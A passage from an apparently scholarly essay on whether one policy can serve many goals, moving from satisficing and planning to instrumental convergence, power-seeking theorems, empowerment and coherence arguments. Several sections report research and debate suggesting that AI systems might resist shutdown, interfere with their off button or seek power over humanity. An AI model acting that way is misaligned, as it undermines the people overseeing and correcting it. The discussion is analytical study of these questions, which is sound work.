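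A further result guarantees a minimum number of such options when all the outcomes fall into separate groups, where the agent can rank any two outcomes within a group but no two from different groups. At least as many outcomes then stay open as there are groups. Ordinary gaps in a person's rankings often violate this condition. In the table of careers, the person can rank much better-paid law against both ordinary law and music, but can't rank ordinary law against music, so the careers don't divide into such groups. The guarantee suits goals that no improvement, however large, can make comparable.

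Whether this is enough depends on why one wants an agent to have incomplete preferences. Petersen wrote in support of Thornley's proposal for AI systems that let people shut them down. Such a system is meant to have no reason to interfere with its shutdown button because it has no preference between some outcomes in which people press the button and others in which they do not. A reader commenting on Petersen's article objected that the rule only makes the completion of preferences happen earlier, when the system picks a plan. From then on, the system acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. If the plan involves preventing people from pressing the button, the system will do so, even though another plan was equally permissible.

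The objection is strong for that purpose, because what matters is what the machine does. It is much weaker against a person choosing between law and music, who needs only to avoid a career worse than another they could have had. They can do that without deciding how much pay a year of playing the clarinet is worth.

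## The case for meeting targets instead of optimising

No policy is best for every goal, but a single policy may be good enough for all the goals an agent has. On this view, the impossibility of optimising every goal matters less than it seems, because the agent can set a target for each goal, meaning a level that counts as enough, and try to meet them all. For example, someone choosing between law and music may want a salary that covers the rent and work that they enjoy. A career that offers both meets both targets, even if another pays better.

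An agent that sets a target for each goal can succeed if some available policy meets every target. With ten hours to divide between projects A and B, an agent can meet targets of six hours for A and four for B. Targets of six hours each would take twelve hours, so no policy meets both.

Targets can even reconcile a goal with its exact reverse. Suppose one person wants a room as warm as possible and another wants it as cold as possible. No temperature is best for both, but 20 degrees satisfies both if the first accepts 18 or above and the second accepts 22 or below. The reversal proof doesn't apply here, because it concerns only the best attainable scores.

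Even with targets, no policy can serve every conceivable goal. Suppose there are n possible outcomes and n goals, each to bring about a different outcome. By the earlier argument about averages, the goals' average chance of success is always 1/n, so no policy can give every goal a better chance than that, or more than 1% if there are a hundred goals.

### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), proposed targets as part of a more realistic theory of choice. In the classical theory, an agent knows what each option might lead to, ranks all the possible results and calculates which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people do or could do this in complicated situations. He suggested that they often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, then look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In a 1956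 sequel, he called this satisficing. His work helped start the study of bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the term now covers a wide range of theories that do not assume perfect rationality.

Simon's main example of limited computation is chess. He estimated that there are about 10²⁴ possible sequences of sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking only for a clearly winning line, he reduced the variations he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two positions. Chess favours this approach, though, because a player who finds a forced win has also found the best possible result.

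Selling a house is a harder case, because a seller who considers any price above $15,000 satisfactory might still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. Simon replies that the seller may have to accept or reject each offer before the next one arrives, and so may never get to choose between the two prices. He adds that if extra money matters less to the seller as the price rises, dividing prices into satisfactory and unsatisfactory may be a good enough approximation.

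A target can also be part of an optimal policy. Simon shows that if the seller knows how likely each offer is, the best minimum price for today is the average price they can expect by waiting. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, any amount between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller must accept the last offer if they have refused the others. The last offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above that. This policy yields $16,250 on average from the last two days, so that is the right minimum for the first day. A seller who doesn't know the probabilities can't calculate these minimums, and Simon expects them to start with a high minimum and adjust it as offers come in.

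For some choices, people have even less information to calculate with. *Rationality Within Reason*, a 1992 article, describes someone deciding whether to fight for a cause or stay with a family that needs them. The person can only guess at the outcomes and knows neither their probabilities nor their utilities, but might still be able to judge whether an option leaves the family safe enough.

Limited knowledge and computation are reasons to set a target even for a single goal. Another reason is that some needs can be fully met. An animal that has eaten enough gains little from more food and can look for water instead. Simon's 1956 paper includes a model of an organism that searches for scarce resources and needs to find enough food in time, rather than as much as possible. *Simon’s satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a computer simulation loosely based on that model, illustrates how much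 the search depends on the organism's range of vision and on moving fairly directly.

Simon extends the method to goals without a common denominator, such as the salary, climate and prestige of a job. Each goal i has its own target kᵢ, and an option that scores Vᵢ on goal i is satisfactory if

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i.

Meeting targets doesn't require an exchange rate between the goals. Someone with one target for salary and another for climate doesn't have to decide how much money a sunny day is worth.

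If outcomes depend on chance, the agent must also decide what counts as meeting a target. Simon's 1953 draft of *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists several options: the agent could require every possible outcome to reach the target, require only the expected score to reach it, or limit the probability of falling short. If a coin toss decides which of the two projects gets all ten hours, each has an expected score of five, which meets a target of five for each, but one project still ends up with nothing. An agent that wants progress on both therefore needs to require every possible outcome to reach the targets.

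### Plans that can always be extended

Simon's agents settle for less than the best because the best is too hard to find. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that in most cases where people make plans, there is no best plan.

In one of his examples, a robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and delivering it to the first has the higher expected value. Delivering it to the second and then recharging the battery has a higher expected value still, and this plan is a rival to the first because only one office needs a copy. But delivering the document to the first office and then recharging is better than either. One can nearly always add another worthwhile errand to a plan, so nearly every plan has a better rival. If it were rational to adopt a plan only when no rival was better, it would hardly ever be rational to adopt one.

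Pollock argues that combinations of unrelated errands should count as plans, because such a combination is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a one-ton truck has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, so two trips may be better, and the plan to make two trips just combines two separate plans.

A complete policy cannot be extended, because it already covers everything the agent will ever do. Pollock accepts that one could compare complete policies, but he thinks no real agent could construct one for the whole world. An agent that distinguished situations by only 300 yes-or-no properties would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. His argument concerns the partial plans agents can make, so it does not affect the reversal proof, which is about which complete policies exist.

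An agent can sometimes find the best plan even when the number of possible situations is huge, as another of Pollock's examples shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that costs $2 to press. Pressing it makes a robot arm try to remove the block, and each success earns $100. Each block has an even chance of being greasy, and the arm can lift a greasy block only one time in ten. The agent may press a button 300 times and can pay to look at the table between presses. Without considering every possible situation, people quickly see that they should press each button once and not look. A first press earns $53 on average, while pressing again after a failure earns only $8. None of the planning programs that Pollock had surveyed could solve the problem. The example has a best plan because its rules fix what the agent can do and what counts as success.

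For open-ended planning, Pollock recommends adopting good plans and improving them. The agent's master plan, M, combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. The agent should make a change C to the master plan if the result, MΔC, has a higher expected value:

EV(MΔC) > EV(M).

A change can remove some plans and add others, such as replacing the truck's single trip with two. Pollock distinguishes this approach from satisficing, in which an agent rejects any plan below the target and keeps one that meets it. His agent adopts any plan that is better than nothing, but replaces it when it finds a better one.

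Pollock's rule requires a single utility function to calculate expected values, so it does not by itself help an agent whose goals have no common scale. Such an agent could limit itself to changes that help at least one goal and harm none, but that would not resolve any conflict in which helping one goal means harming another.

### When conflict between goals is a defect

Targets fit Edvardsson Björnberg's account of why people set goals, which is that they want to achieve them and believe that setting them makes success more likely. Someone who decides to submit a philosophy paper on Thursday stops considering spending the week climbing. Shared goals also help people coordinate, as when a football team agrees on how to play a match. A goal serves these purposes best if it is precise, attainable (or at least approachable) and motivating, and if the agent can check their progress towards it.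 A goal of spending six hours on project A is easier to plan around than one of spending as long on it as possible, because the second has no stopping point.

Edvardsson Björnberg calls a conflict between goals hard if no reasonable compromise is available. For example, a council that can afford either a football field or an ice rink gains nothing by spending half the money on each. A conflict between care for the elderly and new playgrounds is softer, because the council can spend more on one and still do something useful for the other. The council can resolve a soft conflict by lowering its targets, but in a hard one it has to give up a goal.

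In another of the article's examples, two Swedish agencies wanted to change the temperature of food-handling premises from 8 °C. One wanted 4 °C for hygiene, and the other wanted 12 °C to protect the workers' health. No single temperature meets both targets, and staying at 8 °C meets neither.

Edvardsson Björnberg compares goals to intentions, because adopting a goal commits an agent to act. It is easier to desire two incompatible things than to intend both. But having conflicting goals is not always irrational, because people often can't tell in advance whether their goals will conflict, and they may later find a way to achieve both. They could rule out conflict only by avoiding any goal that involved a real commitment, which would defeat the purpose of setting goals.

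Conflicts between goals do the most damage when nobody has decided which goal comes first, especially if the conflicts are hard. National governments often give local authorities several goals without saying which take priority, so the work is poorly coordinated. Edvardsson Björnberg therefore suggests taking the principles for ranking goals into account when judging whether the goals are coherent. A set of goals that contains some conflicts can then still guide action, but only because ranking principles separate from the targets settle those conflicts.

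### How planning systems handle conflicting goals

Designers of software agents have had to build in such principles. In *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf describe a method for programs that keep an explicit list of their goals. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention.) The program pursues only goals that do not conflict and keeps the others waiting. When an active goal ends, it checks whether any of the waiting goals can resume.

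One example is a cleaning robot that looks for rubbish by day and patrols by night. Keeping its battery charged takes priority over everything else. Removing rubbish it has already found takes priority over looking for more, and the robot removes one piece at a time, starting with the nearest. It can therefore achieve in turn goals that it could not pursue all at once.

The programmer sets the priorities, which must not be circular. The method also compares goals only in pairs, so it can't represent two goals that together outweigh a third, and it doesn't detect when plans need the same resource. Pokahr and colleagues contrast it with an approach by Thangarajah and others, which uses more detailed information about each plan's conditions and effects to postpone plans that would interfere with one another. Neither kind of scheduling helps when there isn't enough time for every goal, such as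 when two six-hour tasks must be finished in ten hours.

### When no policy meets every target

If the agent with ten hours has targets of six and six, it must lower at least one of them, and the targets do not determine which. Before lowering either, it can look for new options, such as a tool that makes the work faster. Simon gave students and friends a problem with an option that promised either a very large profit or ruin. They were reluctant to stick to the options he allowed and tried to invent safer ones.

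Simon expects an agent's targets to fall when its search fails and to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find. Lowering the targets makes it likely that the agent will eventually find an acceptable option, but it does not settle which goal should give way. Even lowering them evenly can mean different things. If the targets are eight hours and four hours but only ten hours are available, taking an hour from each leaves seven and three, while reducing each by a sixth leaves 6 hours 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes. The agent must still decide how much each goal should lose.

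Strict targets can also force a poor choice. They rule out a job that pays slightly less than the salary target, however good it is in other ways, but allow a dull job that just meets every target. The agent can lower the salary target to take the better job, but then it is trading one goal against another.

Someone who favours targets can reply that the agent needs to settle only the conflicts that arise. It might protect one target, as the cleaning robot protects its battery, or learn from experience which shortfalls it can tolerate. Neither approach requires a common scale for settling every possible conflict in advance. This is a considerable advantage if conflicts are rare. But if time or money is always short, the agent will constantly have to decide which goal to sacrifice, and targets will save it little work.

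### When many policies meet the targets

Easy targets cause the opposite problem. Suppose the agent with ten hours needs only four hours on A and three on B.

| Hours on A and B | Meets both targets | Pareto-efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | Yes | No |
| 5 and 4 | Yes | No |
| 5 and 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 and 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 and 0 | No | Yes |

In whole hours, ten divisions meet both targets, and six of them leave time unused. Simon suggests taking the first satisfactory option the agent examines, which could be four hours and three hours, with the remaining three wasted.

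The agent can avoid this by choosing a Pareto-efficient policy among the acceptable ones. If there are finitely many policies and at least one meets every target, such a policy exists. The agent can start with any acceptable policy and switch whenever another does better on one goal without doing worse on any. Each new policy still meets every target, because no score has fallen. The switches must end, and they can end only at an efficient policy. In the example, this leaves four divisions: four and six, five and five, six and four, and seven and three.

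The agent can treat these four as unranked options and pick any of them, or it can raise its targets until fewer remain. Adding an hour and a half to each target gives 5.5 and 4.5 hours, which only one division meets. Adding all three spare hours to A's target gives 7 and 3 hours instead, so the result depends on how the agent raises its targets.

Requiring efficiency can also bring back the work that satisficing was meant to avoid, because confirming that no policy is better may require examining all of them. Simon points out that an agent could calculate how long to keep searching if it could measure the effort and benefits of further search, but he thinks agents generally do not know how much effort it would take. A more practical rule is to make any improvement that is easy to find, such as using the idle hours, and to switch later if a better policy turns up, as Pollock recommends. The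 agent may still waste a little time, but it will not leave three hours idle when either project could use them.

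## The case for keeping options open

An agent that doesn't yet know which of its goals will matter most can put off choosing between them. In the meantime it can gain things useful for many goals, such as money, knowledge and freedom of action. School leavers do this when they pick subjects that leave several careers open. For a while, a single policy can serve goals that will later conflict.

### A fork with three outcomes

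Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Going left leads to outcome A, and going right leads to a choice between B and C. Only the final outcome matters, and it scores 10 if the agent ranks it first, 5 if second and 0 if third. The agent could rank the three outcomes in six ways.

| Ranking, best first | Best first move | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Left | 10 | 5 | 0 |
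| A, C, B | Left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B, A, C | Right | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | Right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C, A, B | Right | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | Right | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Average | | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Going right is the best first move under four of the six rankings. But each outcome is best under only two, and all three outcomes have the same average across the rankings, as the earlier argument about averages implies.

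Going right is better than going left if the agent learns its ranking just before the second choice. If the six rankings are equally likely, the agent can then take whichever of B and C it ranks higher, which scores 8.33 on average. Going left scores 5 on average, and so does going right and then choosing blindly. The gain therefore comes entirely from information that the agent can use at the second choice.

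If the six rankings are instead six goals that all matter, the agent has nothing to learn. It still has to choose between B and C, and it can no longer reach A, which was best for two of the goals.

### Instrumental convergence

The best-known version of this idea concerns artificial agents much more intelligent than people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, assumes that such agents could have almost any final goal, meaning one they pursue for its own sake. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping their current final goals, better reasoning and knowledge, better technology, and resources.

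Philosophers had applied similar ideas to people long before. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin mentions John Rawls's primary goods, which are things a reasonable person would want whatever their idea of a good life. Rawls used them to argue for principles of justice that people with different aims could all accept.

Bostrom's thesis allows for many exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and a latecomer may find that rivals already hold all the resources. Better technology can also be bad for some people's goals, as mechanical looms were when they made handloom weavers' skills obsolete. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

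The second item on the list, keeping one's final goals, matters for any agent that plans to wait. Money saved for a career in music won't further that career if the saver comes to prefer law. Bostrom infers that an agent usually has reason to prevent such changes, although he notes that people sometimes welcome them, as when they decide to have a child they expect to come to love. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, an agent can rationally keep its options open and then use them for something it does not now want.

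### The power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues formalised part of Bostrom's thesis, and the fork is a simple case of their argument. Going left is best for the ranking A, B, C. Swapping A with B gives B, A, C, for which going right is best. The same swap turns each ranking that favours left into a different one that favours right, so at least as many rankings favour right as left. Swapping A with C instead produces two more that favour right, which makes four against two.

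The general result has two conditions. First, swapping the labels of some pairs of states must turn everything the agent could do after going left into something it could do after going right. Second, no other first move may lead to the states on either side. If both conditions hold, then for any reward function, at least as many of the possible ways to rearrange its rewards among the states make going right optimal as make going left optimal.

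The relabelling has to preserve the timing of each visit, because an agent may value early rewards more than late ones. If the agent cares only about its next step, later options don't matter to it, so left and right are equally likely to be best when the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution.

At the other extreme, an agent may care only about its average reward over an endless future. It then matters where the agent can end up for good, but not how long it takes to get there. This makes the symmetry much easier to find. In the video game Pac-Man, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can go left and die, which leads to a single "game over" state, or go elsewhere and keep thousands of other endings within reach. Turner and colleagues prove that, in such cases, most rearrangements of a reward function make it optimal to avoid the "game over" state. They infer that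 such agents would tend to avoid being shut down.

These results concern agents that act optimally and can observe their whole environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that similar results can hold for agents that aren't optimal, if changing their settings, such as the utility function, redirects their choices. Suppose that every setting that leads to A has n rearrangements that lead to B or C instead, and that no two settings share any of these rearrangements. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B or C as lead to A, and at the fork n is 2.

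Some very bad decision-makers pass this test. An agent that always picked its worst outcome would also go right for four of the six rankings, since B or C is worst in four of them. An agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random would go right two times in three, whatever its ranking. The tendency to go right therefore comes from the larger number of outcomes there, and doesn't require good planning. Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" decision-maker that fails the test because it chooses A under every setting.

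### Measuring open options

Researchers have proposed two main kinds of measure for how many options an agent has, and both require deciding which goals count. This suggests that keeping options open is not a neutral way to serve all goals.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the first, empowerment, in 2005. It is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens later:

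empowerment = max I(actions; later state),

where I is the mutual information, measured in bits, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the two extremes. Empowerment is zero if the agent's actions make no difference, and log₂ N bits if the agent can bring about any of N distinguishable states at will. At the fork, an agent that has gone left has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, while one that has gone right has log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

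*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that the formula for empowerment contains no goal. But someone still has to choose how far ahead to look and which differences between states to count. Suppose a visitor to a hall with four side rooms must enter one of them at the first step and return to the hall at the second. The visitor's empowerment is 2 bits looking one step ahead and zero looking two steps ahead. Turner and colleagues describe a similar case, in which empowerment does not converge as the horizon grows.

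The choice of which differences to count matters even more. According to *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, the measure covers only influence that the agent can perceive through its own sensors. An agent that cannot tell B from C therefore has no empowerment after going right. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) explicitly treats a "sensor" as a selection of the parts of the future that the agent seeks to control. For example, one room might have ten switches that control ten lamps, and another might have a doctor who can give a single dose of medicine to either of two patients. If every pattern of lamps counts as a different state, the first room offers 10 bits and the second only 1. Anyone who thinks the doctor's options are more important is already using a goal to decide what counts.

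*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, the control an agent has, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. A prisoner who wrongly believes that the door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment. The same work notes that once an agent acts on a particular objective, it has fewer ways of acting left, so its empowerment falls. An agent that only maximised empowerment would therefore avoid committing to anything.

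The second kind of measure starts from goals. The attainable utility of a goal, at a given point, is the highest expected utility that the agent can still achieve for it from there. Averaging this over a collection of goals gives a measure of how well placed the agent is to pursue them. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s, γ) is the largest total reward attainable from s with discount factor γ, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

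If the value of each outcome at the fork is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, average attainable utility is 1/2 after going left and 2/3 after going right. But this result depends on how goals are distributed. Suppose there are three goals, each satisfied by a different outcome, and let p be the weight on the goal that A satisfies. Average attainable utility is then p after going left and 1 − p after going right, so going left keeps more utility attainable whenever p is above 1/2. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a distribution concentrated on the shutdown state gives that state the greatest possible power.

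Even with a fixed distribution, the more powerful position can be the wrong one for most goals. In another of their examples, one route can reach three final states and the other only two of them. The first route has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But it takes longer to reach the two states they share, so the second route is optimal with probability 2/3.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so that an agent with unknown goals is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful one. By "unknown" he means that the goals come from a random process that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function and never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely.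 In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each.

| The agent's goal | Score if it can rule out one outcome | Score if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good (1) and one is bad (0) | 1 | 0.83 |
| One outcome is good (1) and three are bad (0) | 0.33 | 0.5 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the best. Which position gives more power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. Treating outcomes symmetrically does not determine which kind is more common.

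Tarsney also shows when a neutral comparison is possible. If one position gives an agent every lottery over outcomes that another does, and some further ones, it is at least as good for every utility function and better for some. Information the agent can get without giving anything up is an example, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. The statistician I. J. Good proved a similar theorem. But few real choices are like this, because most rule out some options. At the fork, for example, going right loses A and going left loses both B and C.

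### Whether agents would pursue power

An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument that AI systems will seize power requires the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

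Turner and colleagues agree that their theorems do not prove this. Tarsney defends the weaker claim. He grants that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself, but says that if we know nothing about its preferences, we have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power-seeking than to like it. He adds that near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty, would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless getting it required great sacrifices or their prospects were already very good. This reply is fair for an agent whose goals are wholly unknown, but weak for an agent like Thorstad, whose scruples are known.

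In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) also attacks the practice of counting options. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of a reward function favour entering it. Likewise, at the fork, dividing A into three outcomes that differ only in the colour of a door makes going left the best first move for three fifths of all rankings.

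A defender can answer that sensible agents would not care about the colour of the door, so the three versions of A are really one outcome. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for that answer, but points out that it abandons the method of counting, because counting agents' options now requires knowing what they care about. The objection leaves the theorems intact but undermines the claim that they apply without any assumptions about goals.

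Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. If an agent ranks A first, the fact that four of the six rankings favour going right is irrelevant to it. Turner and colleagues reply that someone with no information about a reward function should expect it to favour keeping options open. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice. Both sides can be right, because counting the rankings shows which first move suits most of the listed goals, while predicting what a particular agent will do depends on where its goals came from.

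In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample of all possible ones. In any single decision, if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each act. This point is closely related to the reversal argument. When Gallow assigns probabilities to the desires, the agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and give itself more choices later. A simple case of the first tendency is that a coin toss between two outcomes is never better than both of them. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

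Having more choices later differs from having power in the everyday sense. A very wealthy person may have fewer choices than a student if looking after the wealth takes up every hour. Gallow observes that being a billionaire would help with many of one's aims, yet trying to become one can still be irrational, given the time it takes and the likelihood of failure. If power is defined as an ability that requires no sacrifice, it is always worth having, but Gallow adds that the same is true of birthday candles that require no sacrifice.

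Tarsney concedes that his results are elementary but denies that they are empty. Survival usually fits his definition of greater power, because a living agent can often get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. An agent may also give something up or take a risk to reach a more powerful position, which it would never do for something worthless. Some of the remaining disagreement is about whether to compare whole plans or first moves. At the fork, going left to A and going right to B are each better than the other for three of the six rankings, so neither plan has an advantage. Going right has an advantage only when one compares first moves. Gallow has told critics that the natural place to object is the argument's probability distribution over desires, and asks them which distribution they would use instead. That seems the right challenge, since every result in this debate depends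 on which distribution is used.

Sharadin questions a different step in Bostrom's argument, the premise that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The argument needs this premise because, on a widely accepted view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals. Sharadin considers two accounts of what promoting a goal is, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits the goal, and argues that neither supports the premise.

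Probability might not be enough, because someone who can certainly finish a ten-hour task in the time available does not make success any more likely by collecting money. Bostrom answers cases like this with the example of an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. The agent could use further resources to check that there really are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less than the last, but if the agent loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop. A target alone may therefore not limit how many resources an agent wants. Sharadin's question also does not arise for Tarsney's results, because they compare expected utilities and do not refer to promotion. They do, however, assume that agents maximise expected utility.

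### Goals that waiting harms

Some goals depend on acting soon, and waiting makes them harder to achieve. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. If it stopped to improve its reasoning or gather resources, the milk would arrive later. Delay also works against catching a train, treating an infection or having a child by a certain age.

For goals that can wait, the fork gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. An agent that does not know its ranking scores 5 on average by going left and 8.33 by going right and learning before it chooses. If learning takes so long that every outcome loses a fraction d of its value, going right is better as long as

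8.33 × (1 − d) > 5,

which means that d must be below 40 per cent. The same limit applies if going right carries a risk of ending up with nothing. These figures are averages, though. An agent that in fact ranks A first gets 10 by going left and at most 5 by going right, so for that agent waiting is a mistake even if it is free.

Some goals conflict with having options. A person may want a quiet life, or may want others to be able to rely on a promise, which requires giving up the freedom to break it. Bostrom notes that people sometimes prefer not to know certain facts. Gallow mentions that choosing from a long menu takes more effort, and that having more options than other people can cause resentment.

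One agent's options can also come at the expense of another's. Tarsney gives an exception in which friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza at no one else's expense. But when people want different toppings and will not give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others cannot prevent it.

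Keeping every option open is also a policy, with its own results. The agent can reach any of the three outcomes only while it stays at the fork. If it goes right, it gives up A, and if it stays there to avoid giving up anything, it reaches none of the three.

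## Whether favouring some goals requires a goal system

Every policy serves some goals better than others, even the policy of staying at the fork forever. Whether this means that every agent needs a goal system, something in it that directs it towards some outcomes rather than others, depends on what counts as a goal system.

In the weakest sense, an agent has a goal system if its behaviour favours some outcomes. A stronger sense requires a mechanism in the agent that makes it reliably bring about those outcomes in many different situations. The strongest requires the agent to represent its goals explicitly, as a computer does when it stores a target or a person does when they put a resolution into words.

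Three ways of heating a room illustrate the difference. A timer runs a heater from six to nine every evening, so the room reaches 20 degrees in mild weather but only 12 in a frost. A thermostat's metal strip bends as it warms and cuts the current at 20 degrees. A computer stores a target of 20 degrees and uses weather forecasts and electricity prices to choose between heating plans.

| Device | Favours some outcomes | Reaches 20 degrees in varied weather | Represents the target explicitly |
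|---|---|---|---|
| Timer | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Debatable |
| Computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The impossibility result supports only the weakest reading. If an agent's choices make any difference, any policy it follows makes some outcome more probable than another available policy would. This is true of the timer and of a heater controlled by coin toss. The proof does not depend on how an agent chooses, so it cannot show that an agent needs any particular way of choosing.

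### A utility function for any behaviour

One might hope to find a goal system by asking whether an agent maximises a utility function. But every agent maximises one, as a construction by the researcher Daniel Dewey shows. Take any agent, and let A(h) be the action it takes after the history h of everything it has observed and done so far. Give a complete history the utility

U = 1 if every action in it is the one that A prescribes at that point, and U = 0 otherwise.

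The agent always scores 1, and no policy can score more. For the timer, U is 1 if the heater is on from six to nine and off for the rest of the day. If an agent tosses coins, one can treat the results as observations.

The score has to be all or nothing. Suppose a robot twitches once a minute and its fifth twitch will unplug it. If each twitch earned a point, the robot would score more by skipping the fifth and twitching afterwards. Under Dewey's function, it scores 0 if it skips the fifth twitch and 1 if it twitches until the power fails.

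The construction works because the utility function can depend on the agent's actions as well as their results. Omohundro's traveller drives from Memphis to New York to Chicago and back to Memphis, ending up in the same city with less fuel. If utility depends only on the final city and the remaining fuel, and more fuel is better, the trip can't be better than staying at home. A utility function that depends on the whole journey can rank the trip higher, because it can reward driving in circles.

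Edmonds's objection to inferred utility functions applies fully here, since Dewey's function only records the agent's policy in another form. The function doesn't show that the agent contains a mechanism for reaching any goal, let alone a representation of U.

### Coherence and goal-directed behaviour

The same point matters for arguments that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. People have often inferred that advanced AI will behave this way from coherence arguments, which hold that an agent wastes resources by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility.

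The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function like Dewey's, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit it, because it doesn't seem to want anything. The research group AI Impacts agrees in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that coherence is compatible with any observed behaviour, since the agent's utility function might rate that particular history above all others.

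Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not close this gap. It shows that ten numbers can summarise an agent's preferences between infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes. But those numbers can take any values, so the theorem does not restrict which outcomes the agent prefers.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Other critics look for that connection in how agents arise. Natural selection and most AI training methods favour agents according to the later results of their behaviour. An animal that runs in circles until it starves leaves few descendants, even though its behaviour would score highly on some function of its whole history. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed animals and machines, but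 it depends on facts about selection and training that are not part of the theorems. Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems.

Grace argues against Shah that coherence arguments still imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. One way to understand this force is that an agent that cares even slightly about certain outcomes has a reason to drop habits that waste what it cares about, and so pursues those outcomes more consistently. This is plausible for an agent with several half-formed aims, but it doesn't apply to the twitching robot, which has no aims. Pressure towards coherence can therefore strengthen a goal system, but it doesn't explain why an agent has one.

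### Why behaviour does not reveal the goal

If an agent does have a goal, one might expect its behaviour to reveal it. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that behaviour alone does not, even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. They describe an agent as a pair, consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits the policy π if

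p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

Suppose someone turns on the heating every evening. They may like warmth and plan well. They may equally hate warmth and always choose the worst action by their own standards. Or they may not care about the temperature and act from habit.

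Scientists often choose between explanations that fit the data by preferring the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong argue that this doesn't help here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Three strange pairs are among the simplest for any policy:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
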